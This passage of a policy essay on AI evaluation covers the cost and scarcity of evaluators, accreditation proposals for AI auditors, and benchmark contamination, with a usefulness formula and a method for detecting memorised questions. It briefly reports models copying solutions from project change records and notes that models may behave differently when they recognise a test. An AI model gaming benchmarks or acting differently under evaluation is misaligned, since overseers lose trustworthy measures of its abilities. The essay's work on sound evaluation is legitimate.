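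Supervised laboratory studies are the AI evaluations most likely to be kept because of what has been invested in them. METR's study with novices, run with the organisation Active Site, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four leading models while it was running. The study measured how well novices do without AI, a baseline that would not transfer to a different set of tasks. METR points out that a later study could be compared with this baseline to see whether AI help has grown. A regulator who changed the tasks would have to recruit and measure a new comparison group, since the original participants are no longer novices, and might reasonably prefer to keep the old tasks.

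At $1.9 million, a new study would still cost only a little over a third of what NHTSA expected child-seat makers to pay each year for keeping the lap-belt test. METR thinks the shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests a study every six months to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. A team of four can adapt a procedure it has already learned, but it cannot design a new study while running the old one.

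### Whether accreditation would tie evaluators to their methods

There are few evaluators, and they already ration their time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model, and as of May 2026 it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the field as growing but still young.

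Several proposals in 2026 would give independent AI auditing official standing. The draft Great American AI Act would have required large developers to be audited twice a year by state-licensed organisations, according to Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?*. In September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each developer, which would stop developers from picking a lenient one.

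Accreditation ties a product laboratory to particular tests. The Federation's plan would accredit the auditor rather than tie it to particular tests, and the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 let verifiers propose their own methods. An evaluator under these schemes could adopt a better test and still be paid for using it, which a product laboratory could not do with a better crib test.

Accreditation could still become tied to a single test. If a federal body assigned auditors, a developer that failed one auditor's test might complain that its rival had faced an easier one, much as Graco complained about differences between crash laboratories. The simplest answer would be to give every auditor the same test, and auditors would soon have to be able to run it to be accredited. Evaluators who had spent $2.9 million on a benchmark would also want it to become the official one, because they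 could recover the cost over more years. The clearinghouse could weaken both pressures by spending some of its fees on new tests and by accepting results from trial versions.

### Tests that models have already seen

Product tests mostly go out of date because products change. Even so, the radial tyres that passed the plunger test could withstand it, whereas an AI model may pass a test only because its training material included that test.

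Esposito and Zhang put both causes into one formula for how well a question tells leading models apart:

usefulness = closeness × (1 − exposure)

Closeness is highest when a question is about as hard as the best models can manage, and falls if the question becomes too easy or is far too hard. Exposure runs from 0, for a question no model has seen, to 1, for one that models have fully memorized. A new benchmark might have 100 questions, each with a usefulness of 1. Two years later, 70 have become so easy that every model answers them correctly, so their closeness is 0. The other 30 are still hard enough but have leaked, and their exposure is 0.5. The benchmark's total usefulness has fallen from 100 to 15, even though its questions haven't changed.

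OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had been exposed to SWE-bench Verified by having one of its own models question them about it. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task after seeing a fragment of its description, and Gemini recalled details of another from little more than its reference number. This can happen without cheating, because the tasks came from public code that AI developers commonly use for training. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen.

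SWE-bench Pro was less affected by this, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* raises another concern, that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

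A rising pass rate may therefore mean that models have become safer or more capable, or only that they were trained on the questions. A regulator who had fixed the test could see every developer pass within two years and conclude that the rule was working. Developers would have little reason to object, since the test would be inexpensive to run and their scores would be excellent. The requirement would stay in force but screen out almost no models.

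Regulators can check whether a model has already seen a test's questions by writing new ones of the same kind and difficulty. Suppose a model answers 92 of 100 old questions correctly but only 71 of 100 new ones. Chance could easily produce a gap of 5 but is unlikely to produce one of 21, so the model has probably seen the old questions or very similar ones. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* suggests that most benchmarks last only months and very good ones a year or two, so regulators would have to repeat the check often.

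Esposito and Zhang would go further by keeping the questions secret and continually replacing them, but would publish the procedure for writing and scoring them. As with the government's classified benchmark, outsiders could not catch mistakes in the questions. The programmer who found the faults in SWE-bench Pro could do so because its tasks were public. A regulator could keep most of the protection that secrecy gives by publishing each set of questions only after retiring it. Outsiders could then find the faults before the same people wrote the next set.
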